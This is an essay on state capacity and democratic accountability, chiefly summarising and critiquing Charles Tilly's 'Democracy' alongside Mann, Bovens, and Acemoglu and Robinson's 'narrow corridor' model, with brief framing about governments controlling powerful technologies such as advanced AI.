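# State capacity, democratic accountability and the control of powerful technologies

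## What state capacity and democratic accountability mean

State capacity is a state's power to make its decisions take effect among the people it governs. Democratic accountability is the duty of those who hold public power to answer to citizens, who can punish them for a bad answer. Officials need state capacity to carry out what voters chose, but if they can get anything done, they may stop asking voters. Governments face the same difficulty when they try to control a powerful technology, such as a nuclear reactor or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system, because a state strong enough to restrain the technology's owners can use that strength for other purposes too.

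The American sociologist Charles Tilly introduced the problem through two countries in *Democracy* (2007). Kazakhstan's constitution described the country as a "democratic, secular, legal and social state". In practice its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, tolerated no serious opposition from press or parties, regularly jailed potential rivals, and won a third term in December 2005 with 91 per cent of the vote. Two months later, members of an elite intelligence unit kidnapped an opposition leader, Altynbek Sarsenbaev, and a former officer of the unit killed him. When Sarsenbaev's allies protested at the government's inaction, a court sent eleven of them to prison.

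Jamaicans could vote their government out, but it could not control its own police. The country had competitive elections, a powerful parliament and formally independent courts. In 2005 Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), gave it a 2 for political rights and a 3 for civil liberties, compared with 6 and 5 for Kazakhstan. Yet Jamaica's police killed people at one of the highest rates per head in the world, and in five years the government had not successfully prosecuted one officer for an unlawful killing. Two-thirds of the 400 firms in a United Nations survey had suffered at least one property crime in 2001.

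### Democracy as a matter of degree

Kazakhstan's constitution shows why Tilly did not define democracy by a country's laws. He also doubted the usual alternatives. A definition based on competitive elections puts Jamaica in the same category as Norway. If democracy is defined by its good results, such as welfare or social equality, no one can then test whether democracy produces them. The political scientist Robert Dahl had proposed a list of six institutions, including free elections, free expression and inclusive citizenship, but a yes-or-no checklist cannot be used to judge whether a country became less democratic last year.

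Tilly treated democracy as something that rises and falls. He asked how far a state acts in line with what its citizens have publicly demanded, and split that into four dimensions (pp. 13–15). A regime (the set of relations between a state and its citizens) is democratic to the degree that it features "broad, equal, protected and mutually binding consultation". This consultation happens in public politics, meaning the dealings between citizens and the state that visibly engage state power, from elections and taxes to protests and coups.

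Breadth is the share of the population included in public politics. When the citizens of Athens voted in 431 BCE on how to answer Sparta's demands, the city's women and slaves had no say. Equality concerns the rights of those who are included. A country where naturalised immigrants have the same rights as the native-born is more equal than one that ranks ethnic groups by law. Protection means security against arbitrary acts by the state's agents, which Jamaicans lacked when facing the police. Consultation is mutually binding when its results commit both the state and its citizens. A pension office meets that test if it has an enforceable duty to pay everyone who qualifies, but not if applicants need a bribe or an influential relative.

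Net movement up these dimensions is democratisation and net movement down is de-democratisation, as when Hitler took power in Germany in 1933. Tilly usually averaged the four into a single score because he thought they roughly correlated. A single score is convenient, but it would barely move if a government extended the vote while stripping away protection. Tilly stressed that breadth and equality alone do not make a democracy, since authoritarian rulers have often imposed a uniform citizenship from above.

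### Capacity, and four kinds of regime

Tilly used a separate variable, state capacity, for whether the state can deliver what citizens and officials have agreed. He defined it as how far the actions of state agents change the resources, activities and connections of the people they govern (p. 16). When officials of a high-capacity state redistribute wealth, they change both people's incomes and the geographic distribution of wealth. Officials of a low-capacity state have much narrower effects, however hard they try. He scaled capacity against actual states since 1900, with the Somalia of 2006 near the bottom and Nazi Germany on the eve of the Second World War at the top.

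Political scientists disagree about whether to measure capacity by its effects. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, object that anyone who does so may mistake a decision to hold back for an inability to act. For example, a state whose parliament chooses low taxes would look like one that cannot collect more. They prefer to examine the state's resources, organisation and territorial reach. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, likewise treat capacity as latent, since a state does not always use all it has. Tilly's explanation of capacity partly answers the objection, because he asked what happens whenever state agents do act. But it does not help much with powers that a state has never tried to use, and much of the argument about new technologies concerns such powers.

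Crossing the two variables gives the four types of regime that he set out on pages 18 to 20.

| Regime type | Examples | Typical public politics |
|---|---|---|
| High-capacity undemocratic | Kazakhstan, Iran | Little public voice unless the state calls for it; heavy involvement of security forces; change through struggles at the top or mass rebellion |
| Low-capacity undemocratic | Somalia, Congo-Kinshasa | Warlords, ethnic blocs and religious mobilisation; frequent violent struggle, including civil war |
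| High-capacity democratic | Norway, Japan | Social movements, interest groups, parties and competitive elections; wide state monitoring; relatively little political violence |
| Low-capacity democratic | Jamaica, Belgium | The same movements and elections, with weaker monitoring, more illegal actors and substantially more lethal violence |

Tilly called the types crude. Their descriptions hold on average but fit some countries badly, as Belgium's place beside Jamaica shows. Most regimes in history have been undemocratic and weak. Strong democracies are rare and mostly recent, and weak democracies have always been rare. Countries also stay in the same type for long periods. Using 2023 data, the Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute, still counted Kazakhstan among the ten states, out of 153, whose capacity most exceeded what their level of liberal democracy would predict.

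Tilly argues on page 15 that both very low and very high state capacity harm democracy. If a state cannot supervise democratic decision-making and put the results into practice, its decisions have no practical effect. Protection suffers most visibly, because a weak state can promise to shield citizens from abusive officials and then do little when abuse occurs. In a very strong state, what state agents decide among themselves can carry so much weight that it overwhelms consultation with citizens. In Kazakhstan, Nazarbayev rebuilt the state after the Soviet collapse while enlarging his own power within it, and both changes soon constrained private firms, the independent press and voluntary associations.

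His claim about weak states is stronger than his claim about very strong ones. He wrote that "no democracy can work" without the capacity in question, which makes some capacity a necessary condition. He wrote only that very strong states run a risk, and he used Norway and Japan to show that a state can be strong without succumbing to it. He gave no figure for how much capacity is too much. His explanation of how regimes move towards democracy, through changes in trust, inequality and independent centres of power, starts from these definitions.

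### What people mean by a strong state

A state can be strong in two senses, which the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the person is at hand. Chinese and Roman emperors had this kind of power, but subjects could often escape it by staying out of sight. A modern democracy has less despotic power and more infrastructural power. Its ministers cannot order a taxpayer's execution, but its tax office can assess and tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

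Mann therefore described the capitalist democracies as despotically weak and infrastructurally strong. Infrastructural power comes close to what Tilly meant by capacity, but low despotic power falls well short of democracy. Medieval kings had to govern through magnates, clerics and towns, an arrangement that was neither broad nor equal.

The two writers also place Nazi Germany differently. Tilly treats it as the maximum of state capacity. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, and he noted that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he was right, consultation can increase a state's capacity, and a government does not have to reduce democracy to gain more of it.

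Mann accepted that the two powers can overlap in practice. The more binding rules a state can make and enforce, the more likely it is to act despotically towards individuals and marginal minorities, even while it remains weak against dominant groups. Such a state might tax every employee at source and still struggle to discipline its largest companies. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on these concepts, argues that the danger is greatest in wartime, when states can use infrastructural power for despotic ends. But it also argues that the same power gives firms and civil society groups channels for contesting what the state does.

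State capacity has several parts, and a state can be strong in one and weak in another. In *State First*, Andersen and Doucette (2020) distinguish control of territory from the rigorous and impartial conduct of public officials. Coercive capacity consists of armed force and control of territory. Administrative capacity consists of merit-based hiring, impartial officials and predictable enforcement of the law. For example, a country's army may control every province while its officials sell licences to the highest bidder. Hanson and Sigman add the ability to raise revenue. They expect the parts to support one another, since a tax office needs good records, trustworthy collectors and some power to compel payment.

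Even within one government, capacity varies from task to task. Dincecco and Wang cite research on the United States government's economic interventions in the 1930s, which found that high capacity in one policy area did not guarantee it in another. States can also lose capacity over time. According to the Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter*, Britain's score on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness fell by 0.65 points between 2005 and 2024. Afghanistan's score fell by less, though Britain started from a far higher level.

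State capacity also differs from the size of government. Hanson and Sigman use the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's distinction between the scope of a state, meaning how many activities it takes on, and its strength in carrying them out. Fukuyama gives the example of the United States, where government does comparatively few things but has great power to make and enforce law within that range. A large public payroll is therefore poor evidence of capacity. High capacity also doesn't mean that a government is good. As the Niskanen Center points out, a government that carried out ethnic cleansing efficiently could score highly on capacity.

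### Being held to account

In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders to count what they owned, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the word "accountability" to this kind of reckoning and observes that the roles have since reversed, with citizens now expecting the authorities to give the account.

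Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars count explanation and debate as enough, but Bovens includes consequences because an official who cannot be penalised is only supplying information. The penalty can be a fine, a prison sentence, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose it itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

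This definition excludes publishing documents, although publication helps because a forum needs the facts. It also excludes consulting people before a decision, because officials give an account after they act. Tilly's broader idea of mutually binding consultation covers both what citizens ask for beforehand and what they can do to officials who ignore them. Citizens can use an election to say what they want and to punish officials who ignored them.

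Private companies can be the actors too, and then the state has to supply most of the forum. Suppose a legislature limits what a chemical plant may discharge into a river. The state needs inspectors who can take samples and who know enough chemistry to tell when the company's own figures are wrong. It has to decide whether the discharge broke the rule and whether the company's excuse is a good one. Then it has to collect the fine or close the plant, over the objections of a firm that may have better lawyers than the ministry. The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, lists much the same tasks: establishing facts, applying standards to conduct, and building the means to sanction it. Without inspectors, the only evidence is what the company reports, and if the inspectors take bribes, the facts never reach a judge.

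Most of this work requires administrative capacity, but the state also needs coercive capacity in case an owner refuses to comply. In doing this work, the state demands accounts from powerful subjects, as William did, while citizens demand accounts from the state. This raises the questions of whether accountability requires a capable state to begin with, and whether a state capable enough to restrain a powerful technology, especially advanced AI, can remain accountable while doing so.

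## Tilly's case that democracy needs a capable state

Tilly argued that democracy on a national scale became possible only once states could deal directly with individual citizens. Before the nineteenth century, most large states governed through intermediaries. A king took taxes and soldiers from great lords, who ran their own domains and sometimes took up arms against him. People on those domains often lived under tyranny, yet the central state had little capacity, because the king could change only what the lords allowed (pp. 18–19). Peasants had few dealings with the central state, so a national vote would have decided little.

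During the nineteenth century many states replaced this arrangement with direct rule. Uniform tax codes, postal services, professional civil services and conscription connected the capital to villages and even individual households. Tilly argues that direct rule made democracy possible but not likely, since oligarchies and fascist tyrannies used the same instruments (pp. 19–20).

State capacity and democracy can then strengthen each other. An expanding state demands more of people, who resist until the two sides settle on terms. Citizens who have won a say also ask the state to do more for them, which requires it to grow (p. 77). But rulers of a capable state are tempted to use it to stay in office and reward their supporters (p. 58). Independent India inherited a disciplined civil service and an effective army from British rule, and its state was strong enough both to jail the opposition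 and to transfer power to it. In 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, facing accusations of electoral fraud, declared an emergency, imprisoned almost a thousand political opponents and imposed compulsory birth control. Two years later she called an election, lost it badly and left power.

For Tilly, whether capacity serves citizens or rulers therefore depends on three other processes: trust networks join public politics, public politics comes to operate separately from categorical inequality, and autonomous power centres lose their independence. He claims that no country democratises without at least part of all three, and that a reversal of any of them pushes a country away from democracy. He offers no general law, standard sequence or set of sufficient conditions (pp. 22–23, 78). Each process consists of smaller mechanisms, such as two political groups forming an alliance. A mechanism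 is an event that has the same immediate effect in many different settings.

### Trust networks

A trust network is a set of strong personal ties, such as those of kin, sect or trade, that people rely on for valued long-term undertakings that others' failures could ruin. A merchant who sends a cargo abroad with a cousin relies on one, and so does an outlawed congregation whose members could betray each other. For most of history people hid such networks from rulers, because a ruler who gained control of one usually either seized its land, money and labour or put it to work for the state (p. 88).

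Networks that stay hidden from the state are bad for democracy. A family that relies on kin for credit, protection and support in old age gains little from voting and a lot from keeping officials away. It can also drop out of politics altogether if a decision goes against it. But Tilly thought democracy was also impossible when the regime completely absorbed these networks, as under fascism or theocracy, because people then had no independent position from which to negotiate (p. 89).

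Democracy needs something in between, where people rely on the state for things that matter to them but can still withhold their cooperation. They pay taxes, serve in the army and sit on juries as long as the government does roughly what citizens have asked of it. Tilly calls this contingent consent, and it led him to conclude that a kind of distrust is a necessary condition of democracy (p. 94).

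Tilly lists signs that networks are joining public politics (p. 90). Parents send their children to state schools and let them serve in the national army. Couples register their marriages and use the certificate in legal matters. Traders ask a court, rather than a relative, to enforce a contract. Households keep their savings in the state's currency or bonds. These practices give people a stake in how well the government performs, but they also require some state capacity. For example, few traders would take a contract dispute to a court that could not enforce payment.

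The Dutch Republic is an early case (pp. 90–91). After the revolt against Spain, its public finances improved and prosperous townspeople, the burghers, began to buy government securities in large amounts. By 1700 they had more capital in government bonds than in any other investment, including land and houses, so their families' fortunes depended on the survival of the regime. Tilly quotes the historian Marjolein 't Hart, who explains that the main lenders were magistrates and politicians themselves, who knew the officials receiving their money and had a good deal of local control over them. This integration was therefore limited to an elite, and ordinary Europeans and North Americans did not put major parts of their savings into government securities for another two centuries.

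In the United States the same process reached much poorer people, in a rougher form. Volunteer fire companies in nineteenth-century cities typically recruited from one working-class ethnic group in one neighbourhood (pp. 83–86). Seven companies operated within a few streets of each other in Southwark, then a suburb of Philadelphia. The Shiffler Hose Company, made up of native-born Protestants, fought the Irish Catholic Moyamensing Hose Company and its allied gang, the Killers. The Killers often lit fires to ambush the Shifflers who came to put them out, and the Shifflers started bringing muskets.

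Members also depended on these companies for burial insurance and mutual aid, and party organisers found them a convenient place to recruit votes. Tilly accepts that the companies served narrow interests and deepened ethnic divisions, but he credits them, along with ethnic militias and mutual aid societies, with bringing newcomers partway into national politics and giving them practice in running organisations. Over the same period, voters grew from about 3.5 per cent of the whole population in the presidential election of 1824 to nearly 20 per cent in the 1870s (pp. 97–98).

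The fire companies were probably a small part of that growth. Many states were also abolishing property qualifications for voting, and Tilly's figures do not separate the two influences. He is more convincing on reversals. From the 1890s, Southern states used poll taxes, residency rules and intimidation to drive black men from the polls. Rich people can also take their own networks out of politics, for example by paying for private schools and guards, or by buying officials' cooperation instead of arguing for a policy in public. A few powerful families can do this quickly, whereas drawing millions of people into politics takes decades. Tilly uses this difference to explain why countries usually lose democracy faster than they gain it (p. 96).

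### Inequality outside politics and inside it

Brazil, India and the United States have more or less working democracies despite vast wealth inequality, so Tilly concluded that democracy does not require material equality (pp. 110, 117). Categorical inequality, meaning lasting inequality between groups such as races, sexes, castes or classes, harms democracy when it carries over into public politics. This happens when the law gives the groups different political rights, or when the main political camps divide exactly along group lines. Members of the richer group then have the means and the motive to escape any decision they dislike.

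Some of the remedies are procedural. A secret ballot stops a landlord from checking how his tenants voted, and a salary for elected officials lets people without private incomes serve. Others change the balance of force, for example when a government disbands the private armies that nobles used to control commoners (p. 119).

South Africa went further than almost any other state in the opposite direction. After 1948 its government used a growing administrative and coercive apparatus to sort people by race and expel African and "Coloured" (the official term for mixed-race) residents from long-established city neighbourhoods. By 1970 the average African income was 6.8 per cent of the average white income. The policy also gave its victims a common enemy. When the government set up separate legislative chambers for Asian and Coloured representatives in 1983, but none for Africans, 575 organisations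 joined in a United Democratic Front against the regime. Strikes, protests and foreign sanctions made the country increasingly hard to govern. In 1994 the African National Congress won 63 per cent of the vote in an election open to all races. Large income inequalities remained, increasingly between classes within the black population, but they no longer determined who could vote.

Tilly calls this an extreme case and concedes that one case does not make a general argument (p. 130). The case also exposes a gap in the argument for capable states, because a capable state can enforce a racial hierarchy as well as equal rights. Tilly found no consistent relationship between a state's strength and how well it keeps categorical inequality out of politics (p. 174).

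### Armies, strongmen and patrons

An autonomous power centre is a body inside or outside the state, such as a warlord's force or an army, that wields power, especially coercive power, without being subject to public politics. If an army can overturn an election, the voters' decision binds nobody. Tilly set out how the loss of such independence leads to democracy in a diagram on page 138, which has four steps:

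1. More people take part in politics, access to political resources outside the state (such as mass media) becomes more equal, and soldiers, officials and strongmen lose the freedom to use force as they please.
2. Autonomous power centres, including the rulers' own circle, lose influence over public politics.
3. The state becomes subject to public politics, and ordinary people gain influence over public politics.
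4. Consultation between state and citizens becomes broader, more equal, better protected and more binding.

He then lists eight mechanisms that drive the chain (p. 141). Two are alliances. Members of a ruling class who have fallen out with the government may look for support among people without power, or a go-between may unite groups that differ in class, religion or region. In France between 1787 and 1789, dissenting high courts and their law clerks allied with city-dwellers against the crown. Many members of such alliances were defending old privileges and did not want democracy, but they made the state answer to forces outside it.

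Three more mechanisms remove or control the people who stand between the state and its citizens. A government can draw regional strongmen into a national coalition. Patronage can decay, as when great landlords turn to commercial farming and expel the tenants who used to follow them. Civilian officials can also take control of the armed forces. Spain's army had dominated politics for two centuries until the dictator Francisco Franco, who had come to power through it, subordinated it to his government. Officers attempted a coup in 1981, six years after his death, but failed (pp. 155–158).

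A capable state can also support democracy by administering its territory uniformly. If one tax code covers a whole country, people can see whether their neighbours pay the same. In Switzerland, privilege had varied from place to place before 1798, when French troops and local revolutionaries installed a government that gave newly incorporated territories the same standing as the old cantons, the country's self-governing regions.

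The remaining two mechanisms involve a bargain. In one, a state may take on a task, such as raising a mass army, that it cannot perform unless citizens cooperate. In the other, people resist, repression fails, and the settlement leaves them with recognised rights. In 1992 and 1993, local officials in Renshou county, in China's Sichuan province, seized televisions, grain and pigs from peasants who would not pay heavy levies. The peasants drove out the officers sent to arrest their leader, Zhang De'an, and burned a police vehicle. The authorities eventually replaced many officials, released peasants who had beaten police and paid towards local roads (p. 144). Tilly expected more such settlements to move China closer to democracy, though he did not take this one as proof that it was democratising quickly. China has remained a one-party state, which suggests that local bargains can go on for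 a long time without changing who rules.

### Russia, 1985 to 2006

Russia is an example of a government carrying out one part of this programme and omitting the rest. In Tilly's account (pp. 133–140), the Soviet Union of 1985 was a high-capacity undemocratic state. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised political openness and a "profound and consistent democracy". The country became freer, and its government lost much of its control. By 1991–92, as the Soviet Union broke up, Freedom House gave Russia a 3 for both political rights and civil liberties, on a scale where 1 is best.

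Under Boris Yeltsin, president through most of the 1990s, power shifted to people whom neither the state nor the voters controlled, even though elections continued. The owners of a few financial and industrial groups, known as oligarchs, acquired the largest banks, important parts of the economy, and newspapers and television stations. Gangsters, private protection firms and ethnic separatists also gained power.

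Vladimir Putin, a former intelligence officer, won the presidency in 2000 and began rebuilding the state. He reduced the powers of regional governors and restrained the media. His government imprisoned Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the country's largest private energy company, and regained control of oil and gas. The campaign against the oligarchs was popular. In Tilly's theory, autonomous power centres like these block democracy.

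It did not make Russia more democratic. In the 2004 election, which Tilly describes as fixed, Putin received 71.4 per cent of the vote and his nearest rival 13.7. The same year a Moscow court sentenced Igor Sutyagin, a researcher who had no access to secret material, to fifteen years for treason. New laws in 2005 ended the direct election of governors and made it harder for parties to register or enter parliament. Freedom House gave Russia scores of 6 and 5 for that year.

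The diagram explains this result, because power had passed from the oligarchs to the presidency and the security services without citizens gaining any new control over either. Putin made no bargain that gave citizens such control, and energy income made it easier for him to govern without one. The second step of the chain requires rulers themselves, as well as other powers, to lose their independence. By that standard, Russia had replaced several autonomous power centres with a larger one. The state had not fully brought armed force under control either, since the army kept what Tilly considered dangerously broad autonomy in the Caucasus. Removing rival powers helps democracy only if the state that removes them also becomes subject to public politics.

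Algeria followed a similar course. Its president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, reduced the political influence of the army's general staff after 1999, but did so by building up a military intelligence service (p. 146).

Tilly nonetheless suggested that later Russians might look back on Putin as the autocrat who took the first undemocratic steps towards democracy (p. 137). If a later government became answerable to citizens, it would not have to fight the oligarchs first. Spain lends this some support, because Franco's control of the army later protected an elected government. But the transition came more than thirty years after Franco's victory, and by then economic growth, foreign ties and workers' organisations had changed what the regime could do. Tilly set no time limit on his suggestion about Russia, so it could not be proved wrong however long autocracy continued.

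### Three paths

Countries can acquire capacity and democracy in different orders, and the order affects what is likely to go wrong. Tilly describes three idealised paths (pp. 161–165) but warns that real countries zigzag.

| Path | Order of change | Examples | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | Capacity grows well before democracy | Parts of the histories of France, Russia, Kazakhstan and China | Rebellion against the growing state; rulers or elites who capture it and keep it |
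| Medium state | Capacity and democracy grow together | United States, Argentina, Spain | Serious internal conflict short of revolution; powerful groups that quit democratic bargains |
| Weak state | Democracy grows before capacity | Jamaica; Switzerland and the Dutch Republic in their early phases | Civil war; armed groups and ethnic blocs that the state cannot contain |

On the strong-state path, a government has already subdued its rivals and its own army when democratisation begins, so it can enforce what citizens decide. Early on, magnates and ordinary people both have reason to rebel against the state's expansion. Later conflicts are over who controls the state, and the stakes are high because it can do so much. If capacity grows far more quickly than democracy, the country passes through authoritarianism on the way to democracy (p. 77), and several of the countries in the table are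 still authoritarian.

A state on the medium path is still building its capacity while it democratises. It therefore spends longer suppressing rival powers, and until late in the process it cannot stop a discontented elite from withdrawing.

Weak states rarely democratised before 1945, because stronger neighbours tended to conquer them. Great powers and international institutions have since kept many more of them in existence. Weak states lose democracy more often than other states, since they cannot disarm challengers, protect minorities or enforce a compromise. Civil wars, which peaked at 28 worldwide in 1992, occurred mostly in weak undemocratic states, apart from a few stronger states with regions beyond their control. Tilly argues that people in a poor country fight over even a feeble government because it offers jobs, bribes and protection that they cannot get elsewhere, and because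 it lacks the means to stop those who try to seize it (pp. 178–179).

Tilly argues that a country's chances of democratising improve most when rulers bargain with citizens, making concessions in return for the taxes, soldiers and compliance they need. An undemocratic state that builds its capacity this way goes on to democratise further and faster (p. 173). A state that builds its capacity on oil income, as Venezuela's did, can avoid this bargaining. Tilly's case for a capable state therefore depends partly on how the state became capable.

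### Democracies with weak states

Some of the world's freest countries seem to contradict Tilly's claim that no democracy can work without state capacity. He names seventeen regimes with very weak states that received Freedom House's best score for both political rights and civil liberties in 2003, among them Barbados, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Tuvalu (p. 175). He argues that they mostly rely on powerful neighbours or former colonial rulers for protection, or survive because larger states hold each other in check.

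This answer is incomplete, and Tilly may have conceded too much. He judged capacity by a state's effects on the people it governs, so a small army does not show that a state has low capacity. Luxembourg could not repel an invasion, but its tax office and courts reach everyone who lives there. A neighbour can defend a small country against outsiders but is much less able to supply it with honest clerks and judges. The microstates are therefore compatible with the narrower claim that democracy needs administrative capacity but can sometimes borrow coercive capacity from other states. Tilly's single measure of capacity cannot test this claim because it does not distinguish between the two kinds.

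Tilly studied Switzerland, a harder case, in more detail (pp. 66–77). After 1815 the Swiss federation had no standing army, no permanent bureaucracy and no common coinage. Between 1830 and 1848 reformers in the richer, mostly Protestant cantons demanded representative government for the whole country. The mountain cantons, which had long practised direct democracy among their male citizens, resisted most fiercely. Armed bands raided neighbouring cantons, and the centre could not stop them. In 1847 the federal assembly sent an army of about 99,000 against a league of Catholic cantons with 79,000 men. The war was short and killed 93 people. The constitution of 1848 gave Switzerland both more democracy and more central capacity than it had ever had.

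The Swiss sequence supports the warning about weak states, since partial democracy without a capable centre had led to civil war. It also shows that democracy can work with little central capacity. In the later nineteenth century the Swiss government remained far weaker than those of France, Prussia or Austria, yet the country became a model of decentralised democracy. The cantons did much of the governing, so a measure of central capacity alone will miss some of what the Swiss state could do. The cantons could keep their troops but lost the freedom to use them against each other, which ended their independence as military powers.

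### Causes that resemble their effects

Tilly lists broader political participation as a cause of democratisation, but breadth is also part of his definition of democracy. A critic can reasonably ask whether he has explained democratisation or only restated his definition. Tilly replies on page 139 that authoritarian governments have often forced people to take part in politics, so participation can grow without democracy. Mass media and easier travel, which are not political reforms, have often made access to political resources outside the state more equal. Military defeat can break an autonomous army without anyone intending to empower voters.

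These replies work for the beginning of Tilly's causal chain, but less well for its third step, where the state becomes subject to public politics, because that is hard to tell apart from consultation that binds the state. The Russian case has this weakness, since he infers that no bargain with citizens took place largely from the rigged election, the new restrictions and the prosecutions, which are also his evidence that Russia became less democratic. Spain is a better test because the army came under civilian control long before free elections returned, so an observer could have recorded that change without knowing about the elections. Dutch bond purchases and enrolment in state schools could also be recorded without knowing whether democracy followed.

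Tilly relied on Freedom House scores and his own reading of political histories, and he admitted that these fall "far short of the precision" needed to verify or falsify his arguments (p. 61). He had no adequate information about trust networks in Venezuela (p. 171). He drew each country's path on his diagrams by judgement, without a published scoring rule, so another historian could place the points elsewhere.

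Tilly also never says how much of each process a country must complete for it to count as "partial". The three processes happened in different orders in different countries. The United States subdued rival armies in its Civil War, and Spain stopped writing social divisions into men's political rights as early as 1890, while in South Africa all three processes happened at about the same time. This variety is consistent with Tilly's view that there is no standard sequence. But race continued to shape American political rights long after the country had, by most accounts, become a democracy. If a partly completed process is enough, then without a threshold almost any democracy can be made to fit his argument.

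Tilly could answer that he was looking for mechanisms, and that detailed histories show better than scores how one event leads to another (p. 72). The political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood praised him for returning history to the centre of research on democratisation. *Political Studies Review* concluded from the book that people who want to promote democracy should support the three processes. Russia suggests caution here too, since outsiders who help a government subdue its oligarchs or warlords may be helping an autocrat.

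### Trust in people and trust in institutions

*The democratic dilemma of trust*, a 2020 essay on the book, raises a different objection. Tilly's theory is about networks of trust between individuals, while people in Western democracies have been losing trust in institutions such as legislatures and public health agencies. Many Americans who despise their government belong to tight political networks and vote regularly. On Tilly's terms, their networks have joined public politics, which should be good for democracy.

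Tilly judged integration by what people do, which partly answers the objection. Someone who uses public courts and saves in government bonds relies on institutions, whatever they say about them, and contingent consent allows plenty of complaint. But voting and campaigning can draw a network into politics even while its members refuse to accept results they dislike. His theory would be stronger if it separated taking part in public politics from accepting its outcomes.

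The essay also points out that citizens as well as states can threaten democracy, and cites the fascist paramilitaries of interwar Europe. Such armed movements fit easily among Tilly's autonomous power centres, but unarmed majorities that want to strip a minority of its rights fit his account less well. He would count their success as a loss of democracy, because his definition includes protection and equality, though he says little about why people come to want such things. The essay traces this gap to his focus on costs and benefits, which leaves out loyalty to institutions that people consider just. He does mention that commitment, such as shared religion or language, can bind people to a government (p. 87), but he treats it as a tie between people and seldom asks what they believe.

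### Whether elites have to agree

Many theories, including one of the best known, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, hold that democracy comes when those in power agree to it, usually because they fear something worse. Tilly accepted that a lasting democracy by definition involves some elite assent, but denied that the assent has to come first (p. 139). Rulers often have their own reasons for starting processes that lead to democracy. Franco, for example, tamed the army to secure his own position.

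The Spanish Republic of 1931 shows both the appeal of this view and its limits. Republicans won the cities in municipal elections, the king fled, and a democratic government took over without any formal transfer of power from the old regime. Much of the right never accepted the Republic, and landowners, church leaders and army officers turned against it. By 1939 Franco had destroyed it. In the successful transitions, elites reached agreements. Franco's political heirs negotiated a new constitution after 1975, and the African National Congress accepted job security for white civil servants and an amnesty for members of the security forces who admitted their crimes.

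Tilly's best reply would be that elites' consent matters less once they have lost the means to refuse. Spanish officers could overthrow a government in the 1930s but not in 1981, whatever they thought of democracy. This argument is persuasive about soldiers but weaker for the wealthy, who need no troops to move their money, buy officials or withdraw from public services.

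## Two rival accounts of how states become accountable

Tilly expected rulers to become accountable when they need something from citizens and have to bargain for it. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson put more weight on whether citizens can organise, and argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty lasts only where state and society gain strength together. Thomas Carothers, a specialist on international support for democracy, argues that a country need not wait for a strong state before it starts to democratise, since autocrats seldom build the kind of state democracy needs.

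### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson borrow the term "Leviathan" from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for an all-powerful state. According to the political scientist Yuhua Wang's summary of their book in *State-in-Society 2.0*, a state that dominates society is a Despotic Leviathan, which keeps order but gives people no say in how it uses its power. Where society is much stronger than the state, the Leviathan is absent. Clans, chiefs and custom keep order instead, but they hold people in a "cage of norms" that the state is too weak to break.

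The corridor lies between these two conditions. When officials gain the power to do more, citizens organise to watch them, and organised citizens then demand services that require a more capable state. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In a 2019 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu gave the example of Lagos, which was once notorious for lawlessness. Some of its politicians promised better schools, refuse collection and tax collection, and encouraged residents to monitor them more closely.

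Countries can also leave the corridor. On this account, landowners in Weimar Germany feared that democracy would take away their estates and influence, so they backed repression over compromise. State and society then fought to destroy each other.

### A contest for power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the argument into a game between an elite and society. The elite controls the state and invests in state capacity, such as tax offices and courts. Society invests in its own capacity to organise and act together. Both investments can benefit everyone, but each side's investment also improves its chances in a contest whose winner takes all of the country's income.

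The state has capacity *s* and society has capacity *x*. The elite wins if *s* exceeds *x* by more than a random amount, which represents luck. Its chance of winning therefore depends on *s* − *x*, and is one half when *s* and *x* are equal.

Each side weighs the investment needed for more capacity against the resulting rise in its chance of winning. That rise is largest when the sides have similar capacity, because a little more can decide the outcome. If one side is far ahead, both have less reason to invest, because the leader will probably win whether or not either side adds capacity.

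Two further assumptions make a gap hard to close: that capacity wears away without maintenance, and that it costs more to build from a low base. A tax office, for example, has to train, pay and supervise collectors before it raises much money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both capacities run from 0 to 1 and that the benefit of extra capacity equals 1 minus the gap between the two sides. Each year, each side invests a quarter of this benefit and loses 0.10 of its capacity to wear. If a side's capacity is below 0.50, the shortfall is subtracted from its benefit before it invests, because building capacity is harder for that side.

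Suppose the state starts at 0.60 and society at 0.35. The gap is 0.25, so the benefit is 0.75. The elite invests about 0.19, and the state's capacity rises to 0.69 after wear. Society has a shortfall of 0.15, so it invests 0.15 (a quarter of 0.60) and rises to 0.40. Both sides keep growing and reach 1 within nine years.

If society starts at 0.25 instead, the benefit falls to 0.65 and the shortfall grows to 0.25, so society invests 0.10, just enough to replace what it loses. Meanwhile, the state has grown to 0.66. The wider gap discourages society further, and by the sixth year society has no capacity left. The state's capacity peaks at about 0.76 and then falls back towards 0.60, because an elite without a serious opponent has little reason to maintain more.

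| Start (society, state) | After one year | Long run | Type of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.69 | 1, 1 | Inclusive |
| 0.25, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.66 | 0, 0.60 | Despotic |
| 0.60, 0.25 | 0.66, 0.25 | 0.60, 0 | Weak |

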